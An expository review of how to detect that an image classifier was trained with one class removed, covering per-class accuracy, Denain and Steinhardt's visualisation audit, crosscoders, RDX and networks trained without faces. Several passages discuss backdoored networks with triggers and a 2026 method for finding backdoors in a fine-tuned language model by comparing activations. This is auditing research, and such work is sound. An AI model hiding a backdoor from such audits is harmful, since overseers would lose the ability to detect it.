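# Dropping a class from training: what trace it leaves and how the absence can be detected

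## What it means to leave a class out of training

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from a training set of photographs that people have labelled. Photographs that share a label form a class, and leaving a class out means deleting all its photographs before training. A network trained this way, called a dropped-class model, performs normally on the remaining classes and fails on the missing one.

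A class may be absent because nobody collected it or because someone deleted it. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, start from privacy law. If all the images in one class of a face-recognition system belong to one person, that person may ask the operator to delete the whole class. Either way, the absence can be hard to detect. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, trained networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with single classes left out. None of the five visualisation methods in their main test could distinguish these networks from normal ones. A network's internal units respond to features of an image, such as fur texture or the shape of a wheel. Denain and Steinhardt tentatively suggested that most features serve many classes, so losing one class changes little inside the network.

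### From photograph to label

ResNet-50 is a common image classifier with 50 layers. It belongs to the family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. These numbers represent features of the image, which grow more complex with depth, roughly from edges to textures, then parts, then something close to whole objects. At the end, the network averages each of 2,048 channels over the image, producing a list of 2,048 numbers that represents the photograph.

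The output layer turns that list into one score per class. In the notation of Baumhauer and colleagues, $f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and a matrix $W$ holds one row of weights, $w_j$, for each class $j$. The score of a class, called its logit, is the weighted sum $\ell_j = w_j \cdot f(x)$. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\sigma_j = \frac{\exp(\ell_j)}{\sum_i \exp(\ell_i)}$$

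The network returns the label with the highest probability. With 1,000 classes, $W$ has 1,000 rows of 2,048 weights, and each row corresponds to one class, such as backpacks. All the classes share the layers before $W$.

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. For a single image, the standard loss is $-\log \sigma_y$, where $\sigma_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. This loss pushes the correct class's logit up in proportion to $1-\sigma_y$ and every other logit down in proportion to that class's probability. Removing the backpack images shrinks the training set by at most about 0.1%, since *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The output layer still has a row for backpacks, but no image ever pushes its logit up and more than a million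 push it down, until the network almost never returns that label. The earlier layers still have to separate purses from mailbags, so they presumably still develop features for straps, buckles and fabric.

*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) illustrates the idea with handwritten digits. A network trained on 0, 6 and 7 learns a straight-line feature from the 7s, and that feature can also represent a 1. A network trained only on 0 and 6 has no feature suited to representing a 1. The argument from shared features therefore holds only if recognizing some remaining class requires the feature that the missing class would have used. How often this is true in large networks is an empirical question.

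### Three experiments under one name

Researchers use "removing a class" for three different experiments, and the traces to look for differ between them.

One way to leave a class out is to delete its images but keep its output. The network still has 1,000 outputs, but no training image ever raises the one for the missing class. Denain and Steinhardt appear to have done this, since they changed the data but kept the training settings of their normal networks. They dropped backpack, academic gown and Welsh springer spaniel, each from a separate network. Accuracy on the missing class fell to 0, while overall accuracy barely changed. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) also reports a drop to zero for every class of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The original network labelled between 95.9% and 98.8% of each class correctly, and networks retrained without a class scored 0.00%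 on it. Such networks are common in research on machine unlearning, which tries to alter a trained model so that it behaves as if some of its data had never been there. The altered model should match a network retrained without that data.

Leaving out a class can also mean removing its output along with its images. Baumhauer and colleagues define their target as a retrained classifier with $k - |C|$ outputs, where $k$ is the original number of outputs and $C$ is the set of deleted classes. Accuracy on a missing class is then zero by construction, so it doesn't show what the network learned. It is more useful to look at which other labels the network gives that class's images. What Baumhauer and colleagues call the naive method imitates this target without retraining, by removing the class's output unit from a normally trained network. Counting outputs cannot distinguish the result from a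 network trained without the class, but its features were learned with the deleted images in the training set.

The remaining experiment removes a subcategory but keeps the broader label. For example, it might delete every spaniel from a dataset that still has many other dogs labeled "dog". Whether a deletion removes a class or a subcategory depends on how specific the labels are. ImageNet labels 120 dog breeds separately, so deleting its photographs of Welsh springer spaniels removes a class. Deleting the same photographs from a dataset with a single "dog" label would remove only a subcategory.

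The network may get some of these images right, because the correct label is still available and familiar dogs resemble unfamiliar ones. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) grouped ImageNet classes into broader ones, trained networks on a random part of the subclasses in each group and tested them on the rest. For example, a network might have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after training on poodles and terriers. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, although people who sorted the same kinds of image lost little. Retraining only the last layer on the unfamiliar subclasses recovered just part of the loss. This is some evidence that the remaining classes don't supply all the features a missing one needs. It is weaker evidence about dropping one class in a thousand, because *BREEDS* made a far larger cut, withholding subclasses from every group at once.

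Leaving out a single subcategory gives mixed results. CIFAR-20 groups the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image set under 20 broad labels. In *Remaining-data-free Machine Unlearning by Suppressing Sample Contribution* (2024), a network retrained without lamps still put 11.31% of lamp images under the right broad label, compared with 74.22% for the original network. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024), a network retrained without rockets got 0.00% of rocket images right. This may be because rockets share their broad label with tractors and streetcars, which look nothing like them. The networks in the two papers also had different overall accuracies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

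Outside controlled experiments, the missing subcategory often has no name. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) describes medical datasets with unrecognised subsets of cases, on which performance can differ by up to 20% even when overall performance looks good. These subsets are typically rare or poorly labelled and need not be absent from the training data, but they present a tester with the same difficulty.

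### Ways of testing a network

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, for example by counting how many of fifty backpack photographs the network labels correctly. A feature-level test uses the activations inside, for example by comparing the 2,048 numbers that two networks compute for the same photograph. Baumhauer and colleagues make a similar distinction between two definitions of successful deletion. The strict one requires that the altered models have the same distribution of parameters as models trained without the class, and the weak one requires this only of the outputs. Someone who examined the internals of a model that satisfies the weak definition could still find signs that it had been altered.

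Activations are hard to compare across networks, because two networks with the same architecture can assign entirely different roles to corresponding units. The linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, is one way around this problem. The experimenter freezes the network and trains a new linear classifier on the features of one layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probe error fell from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last, so the classes became easier to separate with depth. For a dropped class, one could fit a probe to the features of a network trained without backpacks and test whether it separates backpacks from purses. A good score would show that the features are sufficient for the task, but not that the network had learned anything about backpacks, because even untrained layers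 can help. On a handwritten-digit task, Alain and Bengio found that random features alone cut probe error from 8% to 2%.

Judging whether a network is abnormal also requires reference models, which are normally trained networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes such things as the starting weights and the order of the training images. Denain and Steinhardt used twelve. Normal networks differ from one another more than their similar accuracies suggest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in seed. Their accuracies on ImageNet clustered at 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, yet any two disagreed on about 16% of the images. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. ImageNet has 50,000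 validation images, the labelled photographs kept aside for testing, so 16% is about 8,000 images, while a dropped class has only 50. In a list of all the predictions on which a suspect network differs from a normal one, those 50 would be hard to find among thousands of ordinary disagreements.

A tester who has reference models can attempt two tasks, detection and localisation. Detection means deciding that a model is abnormal, for instance because its visualisations differ more from the reference models' visualisations than those differ from one another. Localisation means finding the inputs on which an abnormal model behaves abnormally, such as the backpacks in a mixed set of photographs. The usual measure for localisation is the AUROC, the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one. For example, if two backpack photographs have abnormality scores of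 1.3 and 1.0, and two ordinary photographs have scores of 1.1 and 0.9, the backpack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### One class in a thousand

How visible a dropped class is depends heavily on whether one measures overall or per-class accuracy. Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that a network labels correctly, and per-class accuracy is the same share within one class. The difference is easy to calculate for ImageNet. The figures in the next three paragraphs are calculated unless a source is named.

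A network with 76% accuracy labels 38 of the 50 validation images in an average class correctly. If that class is missing from training, those 38 images, 0.076% of the 50,000 in the validation set, become errors, and overall accuracy drops from 76.0% to about 75.9%. This loss is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which Denain and Steinhardt, quoting D'Amour and colleagues, give as 0.1 percentage points. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found a similar spread in 50 runs of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The best and worst runs were 0.44 points apart, nearly six times the loss from dropping one class, and Picard considers this an underestimate because all the runs started from the same pretrained weights. Dropping about three classes would lower accuracy by 0.23 points, which is more than two standard deviations.

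The net loss could be even smaller, because a network trained without the backpack class can't mislabel photographs of other things as backpacks. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* shows such a gain on CIFAR-100.

In the 2024 paper's experiment, retraining without rockets reduced accuracy on rockets from 94.7% to 0.0%, while accuracy on the other 99 classes rose from 88.9% to 90.1%. Most of that rise probably has a cause other than the removal of "rocket" as a possible wrong answer, such as a difference in how the two networks trained. If the original network's errors on the other classes were spread evenly over the wrong labels, it would have mislabeled only about 11 of their 9,900 test images as "rocket", but the retrained network classified nearly 120 more of those images correctly.

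Per-class accuracy, by contrast, makes the missing class easy to detect. A normal network gets an average image wrong with probability 0.24. If the images were independent, it would get all 50 backpacks wrong with probability $0.24^{50}$, or about one in $10^{31}$. Even five errors on five backpacks would have a probability below one in a thousand. Images of one class are not really independent, and some classes are much harder than others, but the conclusion holds under much more pessimistic assumptions. For a class on which a normal network is only 20% accurate, 50 straight errors would still have a probability of about one in 70,000.

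Some researchers therefore report accuracy separately for the retained and forgotten classes. *UnAct* (2026), an unlearning paper, does this and compares both figures with those of a retrained model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the standard deviation of ImageNet's class accuracies to measure whether a model favours some classes over others, but one missing class would barely change that statistic. If the standard deviation were an assumed 15 points, one class at zero accuracy would raise it to about 15.2. The tester therefore has to look at the accuracy of each class, or at least of the worst one.

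Checking per-class accuracy requires labelled photographs of the missing class. In the ImageNet experiments these are available because the experimenters deleted the class from the training data but left the validation set alone. Someone examining a network in ordinary use may not have them. People who forgot to collect photographs of backpacks for training could easily forget them for testing too, and the table of per-class accuracies would then have no row for backpacks. Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge that their localisation test is easier than the real task for a similar reason, since it supplies the abnormal images, whereas a real auditor must anticipate which inputs will make a model fail. The cases that follow consider whether any test can find a missing class when the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

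## ImageNet networks with one class removed, examined through visualisations

An auditor without labelled photographs of the missing class might look for the gap inside the network. Many methods turn a network's internal numbers into pictures, and a network trained without photographs of backpacks might be expected to produce different pictures from one trained on a thousand of them. Denain and Steinhardt tested this in 2022 and revised their paper in May 2023.

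Visualisations are hard to judge because nobody knows what the correct picture would look like. Denain and Steinhardt avoided this problem by making the same visualisations for normal networks and for networks they knew to be abnormal, then measuring whether the abnormal ones stood out. A method that gives much the same picture for both can't help an auditor, however convincing the picture looks.

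The normal networks were 12 reference models, all ResNet-50s. The abnormal ones were 24 further ResNet-50s of seven types. These included networks trained on noisy photographs, networks trained on photographs with small alterations computed to mislead them, and networks that relied unusually heavily on shape. Some had a backdoor, which makes the network return a label of the attacker's choosing when a photograph contains a particular mark, called the trigger. Others relied on a spurious cue, a feature planted in the training images that correlated with the label but was unrelated to the object. Three were dropped-class models, one trained without backpacks, one without academic gowns and one without Welsh springer spaniels.

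### Five ways to picture a network

Four of the five methods are attribution methods, which mark the parts of a photograph that contributed to a chosen logit. Most of them start from the gradient $\partial \ell_j / \partial x_i$, which measures how much the logit of class $j$ would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly.

Guided Backpropagation computes a modified gradient. To get an ordinary gradient, the computer works backwards from the logit through each layer to the pixels. Many units along the way output zero when their input is negative. Guided Backpropagation lets the signal through such a unit only if the unit was active on this photograph and the signal is positive. The result resembles a line drawing of the details that raised the logit.

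Integrated Gradients deals with a different weakness of the plain gradient, which can be nearly zero for a pixel that matters a great deal, because the logit has already levelled off. The method fades the photograph in from a blank image $x'$ and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell_j\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference between the logits for the photograph and the blank image, so each value is that pixel's share of that difference.

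Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap of regions. It is usually applied to the last block of layers, where a ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, each a grid of 7 by 7 numbers for a standard photograph. If $A^k_{uv}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$, Grad-CAM gives each channel the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

and draws the map $\max\big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\big)$. In a ResNet-50 the output layer works on the average of each channel, so $\alpha_k$ is simply the $k$-th entry of the row $w_j$ divided by 49. The heatmap for "teapot" is therefore the sum of the channels, weighted by the teapot row of the output layer, with negative values set to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation picture, which keeps the fine lines only where the heatmap is warm.

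A Caricature is an image that exaggerates whatever a chosen layer responds to in a photograph, rather than explaining a logit. The computer starts from noise and adjusts a new image $x^*$ until its activations $h(x^*)$ in that layer point strongly in the same direction as the photograph's activations $h(x)$, roughly by maximising $h(x)\cdot h(x^*)$. A Caricature of a dog might be a mass of fur and snouts.

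Deleting the backpack photographs is most certain to affect the backpack row of the output layer. But in the formulas, a heatmap for the teapot logit uses the teapot row, and a Caricature of a hidden layer uses none of the output rows. So unless a picture explains the backpack logit, the missing class can change it only through the layers that all classes share.

### From pictures to a score

Looking at thousands of pictures by eye would be slow and subjective, so Denain and Steinhardt measured the distance between them with LPIPS, which stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would treat a heatmap that had shifted slightly to the left as very different from the original. LPIPS instead feeds both pictures to a separate, already trained network and compares the activations:

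$$d(a,b) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{u,v}\big\lVert c_l \odot (\hat a^{\,l}_{uv} - \hat b^{\,l}_{uv})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat a^{\,l}_{uv}$ and $\hat b^{\,l}_{uv}$ are the activations for the two pictures at one position in layer $l$, scaled to length one, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer. The weights $c_l$ come from human judgements of which patches of photographs look alike, so it's less clear that LPIPS detects every difference that matters between two heatmaps.

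The anomaly score rests on an average of these distances. Write $V(M,x)$ for the picture that a method produces for model $M$ and photograph $x$, and $R$ for the set of reference models. In simplified form, the score of a model on one photograph is its average distance from the references:

$$s(M,x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} d\big(V(M,x),\,V(r,x)\big)$$

The experimenters used 50 photographs sampled from ImageNet and combined the scores into one for the whole network. A reference model's own score comes from its distances to the other references. A method detects a model if that model scores higher than all twelve references. If the references scored between 0.28 and 0.33, for example, a suspect would have to score above 0.33 to be detected. The comparison with the references is essential because networks that differ only in their seed also produce somewhat different visualisations.

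The rule's false alarm rate is one in thirteen, or 7.7%. If all thirteen networks are normal, whichever one is treated as the suspect is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so it comes top one time in thirteen.

### What the pictures gave away

In Denain and Steinhardt's main results, none of the five methods detected any of the three networks trained with a class removed. A few variants in the appendix detected one of the three. By contrast, the test detected every network trained on noisy photographs.

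Testing three models with five methods gives fifteen chances of detection. If the dropped-class models had been normal, the false-alarm rate alone would have produced about 1.2 detections on average. (The fifteen aren't independent, because the methods ran on the same networks and photographs.) The dropped-class models therefore stood out no more than ordinary networks would. A few variants had one detection in three, but chance could easily produce that, especially with several variants to choose from.

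Localisation gave the methods a better chance, because the experimenters supplied photographs of the missing class along with ordinary ones and checked whether the missing class received higher anomaly scores. Counting the variants of each method, this produced 33 AUROCs across the three networks. Only two were above 0.7, both for the Welsh springer spaniel (0.81 and 0.74). A method with an AUROC of 0.81 would help an auditor rank photographs by suspicion, though many ordinary ones would still rank above the spaniels. The corresponding AUROCs for attribution methods on backdoored networks ranged from 0.94 to 1.00.

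The gap between backdoors and dropped classes probably comes from what a heatmap can show. When a backdoored network's input contains the trigger, its label depends on the trigger, so its heatmap highlights a region that the reference models' heatmaps do not. Given a photograph of a backpack, a normal network might output "backpack" and a dropped-class network "mailbag", but both labels depend on the same bag, so both heatmaps can highlight the same region. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) makes the general point that such maps can indicate where the relevant information is while leaving it unclear what that information is. Dropping a class changes what the information is, so four of the five methods were poorly suited to detecting the change, even in photographs that the network always mislabelled.

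It is surprising that dropping the Welsh springer spaniel left a trace, because ImageNet includes several other spaniels that should supply nearly everything a network needs to represent it. Of the three dropped classes, it seemed the least likely to leave one. Perhaps the details that separate a Welsh springer from its closest relatives, such as the exact red of the coat, are useless once the breed is gone, while the straps and buckles of a backpack still help with other bags. Alternatively, dog photographs may produce more variable visualisations than most other photographs, whatever the network. Running the same comparison with a normal network in place of the suspect network would settle this. If spaniel photographs scored high there too, the 0.81 would reflect the photographs more than the missing training data.

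### Do shared features explain the failure?

Denain and Steinhardt tentatively suggest that the visualisations look alike because most features are shared across classes. If so, the networks are alike inside and differ only in the last step, which maps features to labels. This explanation fits what is known about how classifiers learn, but it is unclear how much their own results support it.

Failing to find a difference is evidence that the difference is small only if the method would have found a large one. The networks trained on noise show that the methods can detect some abnormalities, but noise in the training photographs probably changes features throughout a network, which is a far greater disturbance than losing one class in a thousand. The spurious-cue networks are a better comparison because they behaved like normal networks until the cue appeared. They had certainly learned something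 abnormal, yet caricatures, the method that looks most directly at hidden layers, also missed most of them.

A rough calculation shows how much this weakens the argument. Suppose a method misses two out of three networks that have changed inside and twelve out of thirteen that have not. A miss is then only about 1.4 times as likely for an unchanged network as for a changed one. Someone who began with even odds would end at only about 58% in favour of "unchanged". Another miss, by a different method on the same photographs, would add less evidence than a fully independent miss.

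The choice of photographs is a bigger problem for the detection result. The 50 photographs came from a dataset with 1,000 classes, so a random sample of that size has only about a 5% chance ($1 - 0.999^{50}$) of including a backpack, and about a 14% chance of including anything from the three dropped classes. Even if one backpack had been included, it would have counted for only a fiftieth of the average. If its pictures had differed from the references by 50% more than usual, the network's overall score would have risen by 1%.

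Despite its name, the detection test almost certainly measured only whether removing the backpack class changes how a network processes photographs of everything else. The change seems to be small, as far as these methods can detect. This result is relevant to the shared-features account, which implies that the features for teapots and terriers should stay the same. But it hardly tests the account's bolder implication that the network still has suitable features for backpacks, because a network could process every other class as before and have nothing that responds to a backpack.

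A larger random sample wouldn't have fixed this. It takes about 3,000 random photographs to have a 95% chance of including even one backpack, and backpacks would still make up only a thousandth of the average. An auditor could score each class separately, but the detection rule would then raise too many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of one in thirteen, it would flag about 77 of the 1,000 classes in a normal network, so a class that was really missing would be hard to pick out. Identifying it would take many more reference models, or an effect much larger than the usual differences between seeds.

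Localisation used photographs of the missing class, so it avoids the sampling problem and is the better evidence that the internal difference is small. But it has the weakness of heatmaps described above, and its signal is clearest for the class whose absence should have been hardest to notice. Linear probes test the shared-features explanation more directly.

Detecting none of three dropped classes also doesn't rule out a method that works more often than not. If the classes were a random sample, a method that could detect 63% of all dropped classes would still miss all three about 5% of the time. None of the three is especially distinctive, either. A backpack resembles other bags, a gown resembles other long garments, and the spaniel resembles dozens of other dog breeds. The shared-features account is most likely to fail for a class that looks like nothing else in the dataset, so a few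 such classes would have tested it better than more classes like these.

Denain and Steinhardt anticipated the complaint that their tests were too hard and replied that they had designed them to be easy. The tester has a dozen normal networks of the same architecture for comparison, which few auditors of a real system could expect, and in localisation someone has already collected the inputs on which the network misbehaves. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to succeed without them. This is a good argument against relying on heatmaps to find an unknown missing class, but it is weaker as an argument about what the network has learned. The detection test provided many reference models but did not show the tester the network's one weakness, so its failure is better evidence about visualisations as auditing tools than about the features of a network trained without backpacks.

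### Tools that compare two networks directly

Each visualisation in the study describes one network, and the networks are compared afterwards. Researchers have since developed tools that look for differences between networks from the start or split activations into more specific parts. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the dropped-class test using any of these tools between 2024 and 2026, but the closest experiments give some idea of what it might find.

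Many of the new tools build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction is meant to represent something a person can name, such as fins or brickwork. If a normal network had a direction for backpacks and a suspect network had none, an auditor would have reason to check whether backpacks had been left out of the suspect network's training.

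*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of DINO, a vision network that learns without labels, after all photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, had been removed. Tench was not removed from DINO's own training, so the class was missing only from the autoencoders' data. The test was how well combinations of the autoencoders' dictionary entries could pick out tench, measured by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged photographs that are tench) and recall (the share of tench photographs that are flagged).

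The best combination still reached an F1 of 0.80. In the ReLU autoencoder, F1 fell from 0.87 with tench in the training data to 0.74 without it. Precision without tench was 0.94 and recall was 0.61, so nearly everything the entries flagged was a tench, but they missed 39% of the tench. Entries learned from other classes had evidently covered much of the missing one. Tench was an unusually easy case because it was the most linearly separable class in DINO's activations, with an error of about one in 100,000. Detection might be worse for a class that is harder to separate.

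The paper suggests that a drop in performance on one class, with the others roughly steady, may signal that something specific is missing. An auditor could look for the same pattern in a dropped-class model. But seeing the drop requires labelled photographs of tench, and anyone who has those can more easily count how many the network labels correctly. The finding also implies that a combination of entries that detects tench fairly well doesn't prove that tench was ever in the training data.

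Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder to two networks. They join the activations of both networks on the same input into one long list $a = [a_A; a_B]$, compute the dictionary entries from it, and rebuild the list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$, and the last term keeps most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry has separate output weights for networks $A$ and $B$. If the weights for $B$ are close to zero, the entry describes something that only $A$ represents. If $A$ is a normal network and $B$ was trained without one class, an auditor could list the entries that belong only to $A$ and look at the photographs that activate them. The auditor wouldn't need to suspect beforehand that backpacks were the missing class, but the photographs would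 have to include some backpacks.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) applies this design to backdoors, another of the abnormalities in Denain and Steinhardt's collection, but in a language model. It compares a small model, SmolLM2-360M, with a fine-tuned copy by joining 960 activations from each into one list of 1,920 and learning a dictionary of 30,720 entries. It also tries a simpler design that trains the dictionary on the difference $a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}$ between the copy's activations and the original's. Subtraction works here because the fine-tuned model started as the original, so each unit still has much the same role in both. Two networks trained from different random seeds have no such correspondence, so subtracting a normal ResNet-50's activations from those of a dropped-class model would mostly measure how differently the two had arranged their units.

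Crosscoders don't require matching units, but researchers have rarely used them on networks trained separately. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that most published applications had compared a model with its fine-tuned versions. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a conventional language model with one that sends each input through only some of its parts. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variance in the activations, and the paper concludes that the method needs significant work before it captures the differences between such models well. The remaining 13% would matter to an auditor, because a feature that responds to one photograph in a thousand contributes so little to the total variance that a crosscoder could leave it out and still account for almost as much of the variance.

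*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits a single dictionary to several vision networks at once. It can generate images that maximise the same entry in each network, showing how the networks represent one concept differently. For instance, entries for curves produced larger curves in DINOv2, a successor of DINO, than in the other networks. A shared dictionary makes such comparisons easy, but its training favours concepts that the networks have in common. An auditor looking for a dropped class needs to find a concept present in every network but one.

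The method in Kondapaneni and colleagues' paper on visual concepts comes closer to the auditor's question. It extracts concepts from one network and tests whether the other network's activations can predict them. In the paper's illustration, two networks share the concept of a sky background but only one represents a blue jay's tail well. The paper compares networks that differ in size, design and pretraining, but none that lacks a class. The method gathers the images for a class from those that each network assigns to it, and a dropped-class model assigns almost none to the missing class, so the concepts would have to come from the normal network alone. One could then test whether features learned without backpacks can predict, say, how strongly a normal network responds to shoulder straps, which is very nearly the claim in the shared-features account.

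### Planted differences between two vision networks

*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025), a later paper by the same group, is the closest published work to a dropped-class test with a newer tool. It compares pairs of networks whose differences are known. Its method, RDX, looks for groups of images that one network treats as similar and the other does not.

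RDX starts by ranking, for each image, all the other images by their distance from it, separately in network $A$ and network $B$. Ranks avoid the problem that two networks may use quite different scales. If image $k$ has rank $D_A$ from a given image in one network and $D_B$ in the other, the difference is

$$G = \tanh\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{D_A - D_B}{\min(D_A, D_B)}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ was 0.05 or 0.1 in the experiments. Imagine two backpack photographs that are nearest neighbours in a normal network $A$, with rank 1, while the rank in a dropped-class model $B$ is 101. With $\gamma = 0.1$, $G$ is almost exactly $-1$, the strongest possible sign that only $A$ groups them. If the ranks were 500 and 600, the gap would be the same but $G$ would be only $-0.02$, because neither network considers the images similar. RDX then clusters the images by these values and displays small grids of images,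 usually nine, that are close together in one network only.

Several of the planted differences resemble a dropped class. One experiment relabelled every handwritten 5 as a 3, so the network was trained on 5s but not trained to tell them apart from 3s. Another deleted a single concept, such as "spotted wing", from the 112 concept scores describing each bird photograph. RDX displayed the expected difference in both cases, with mixed groups of 3s and 5s in the altered network and mixed groups of spotted and plain wings when the concept was missing. For the relabelled digits, 80 to 82% of the image pairs in its grids were closer together in the network the grid was meant to describe than in the other network.

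Older techniques, including a basic sparse autoencoder, did much worse. On the digit and bird comparisons, their grids were often indistinguishable between the two networks, and at most two grids in six related to the planted difference. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute part of the problem to illustrating a concept with the images that activate it most strongly. Those tend to be clear cases, which both networks handle in the same way, while the networks differ on the doubtful ones. This suggests that a method can miss a real difference between two networks' features because of which images it displays, which is another reason to be cautious about Denain and Steinhardt's negative result.

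Neither experiment removed a class from training. The relabelled network had seen thousands of 5s and learned to treat them as 3s, whereas a dropped-class model has learned nothing about backpacks. Deleting a concept from a finished list of scores is cruder still, because it directly removes information that shared features might have preserved. Using RDX to compare a normal network with a dropped-class model would test the shared-features account. If the account is right, two backpack photographs that are neighbours in the normal network should remain neighbours in the dropped-class model, and RDX should show little difference between the two models.

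RDX is difficult to run on ImageNet because it compares every image with every other. In the RDX paper, it was run on up to 5,000 images. A random 5,000 ImageNet photographs would include about five backpacks, too few to fill a grid of nine. Using all 50,000 validation photographs would provide 50 backpacks but would require 2.5 billion distances for each network, a hundred times as many as 5,000 images require. RDX also produces a set number of grids for any two networks, even if the difference between them is meaningless, so grids from a dropped-class model would need to be compared with grids from pairs of normal networks.

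In June 2022 Denain and Steinhardt published a 44.2-gigabyte archive containing the weights of all 12 reference models and all 24 abnormal ones, the images for both tasks, the visualisations and the anomaly scores. The 12 reference models form 66 normal pairs, and each dropped-class model forms 12 pairs with them. Anyone with the archive could compare the two sets of pairs without training a new classifier.

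## Networks trained without any faces

Denain and Steinhardt's detection test almost never showed a network the class it lacked. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did so deliberately in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They trained a network on ImageNet photographs without faces, then showed it faces and compared its responses with those of a normal network.

Their question came from neuroscience. Some areas of the brain respond more strongly to faces than to anything else, and researchers disagree about whether these areas need experience of faces to develop. Two experiments on monkeys gave conflicting evidence. *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008) reports that infant monkeys kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months still preferred photographs of faces and could tell one face from another. *Seeing faces is necessary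 for face-domain formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) found that monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked the usual face areas but had areas for other categories. According to the New Statesman, the 2017 experiment had only three such monkeys, and their keepers wore welder's masks. The review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) reports that these monkeys looked at hands rather than faces, and that their face areas stayed weak even after they began to see faces. Another review, *Face processing in animal models* (2024), nevertheless cites the research on face-deprived monkeys as support for an inborn, coarse representation of faces.

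Whatever monkeys do without experience of faces might be inherited, but a network starts from random weights and inherits nothing about faces. Xu and colleagues could therefore use a network to study the effect of experience alone.

### Taking the faces out

Xu and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 numbers.

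The researchers first screened ImageNet with face-detection software. Two people then checked the photographs, and the researchers removed any in which either saw the face of a human or another primate, or a face in a cartoon, artwork or artefact. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 remaining photographs, leaving 736 categories and 662,619 training images. The network trained on these images labelled 57.29% of its test images correctly, about normal for an AlexNet.

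The screening did not cover the faces of dogs, cats and other animals. ImageNet contains many dogs, so the network probably saw many thousands of examples of two eyes above a nose and mouth. It would be more accurate to say that the network had never seen a primate face.

### What the features could still do

Xu and colleagues tested whether the face-deprived network's features were good enough to distinguish faces from objects. They kept the convolutional layers fixed and trained a new classifier on the output of the fifth, using 70 photographs from each of 204 object categories and one face category. The classifier recognised 86.5% of new face photographs as faces with the face-deprived network's features, compared with 93.9% with the normal network's. Average accuracy across all 205 categories was 67.4% for the face-deprived network and 68.6% for the normal one, a difference that could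 be due to chance.

Another classifier learned to identify 133 people from 250 photographs of each. Here the face-deprived network was more accurate, at 69.3% against 65.9%. Guessing would give 0.75%.

The error rate for recognising faces as faces more than doubled, from 6.1% to 13.5%, so the paper's abstract is generous in describing this as no significant deficit. The test used the 930 face photographs left over from training the classifier, enough to make the gap more than five times its standard error if the errors are treated as independent.

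Repeating the experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave the same pattern. The network trained without human faces was somewhat worse than the normal one at recognising faces as faces (92.9% against 96.0%) but somewhat better at identifying individuals (65.3% against 59.8%).

Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the networks group faces. In the normal AlexNet, faces lay closer together and further from other objects than in the network trained without faces, which makes them easier to tell from other objects but harder to tell from one another. This may be because ImageNet gives every photograph of a bridegroom the same label, whoever he is, so training doesn't reward preserving the differences between men's faces.

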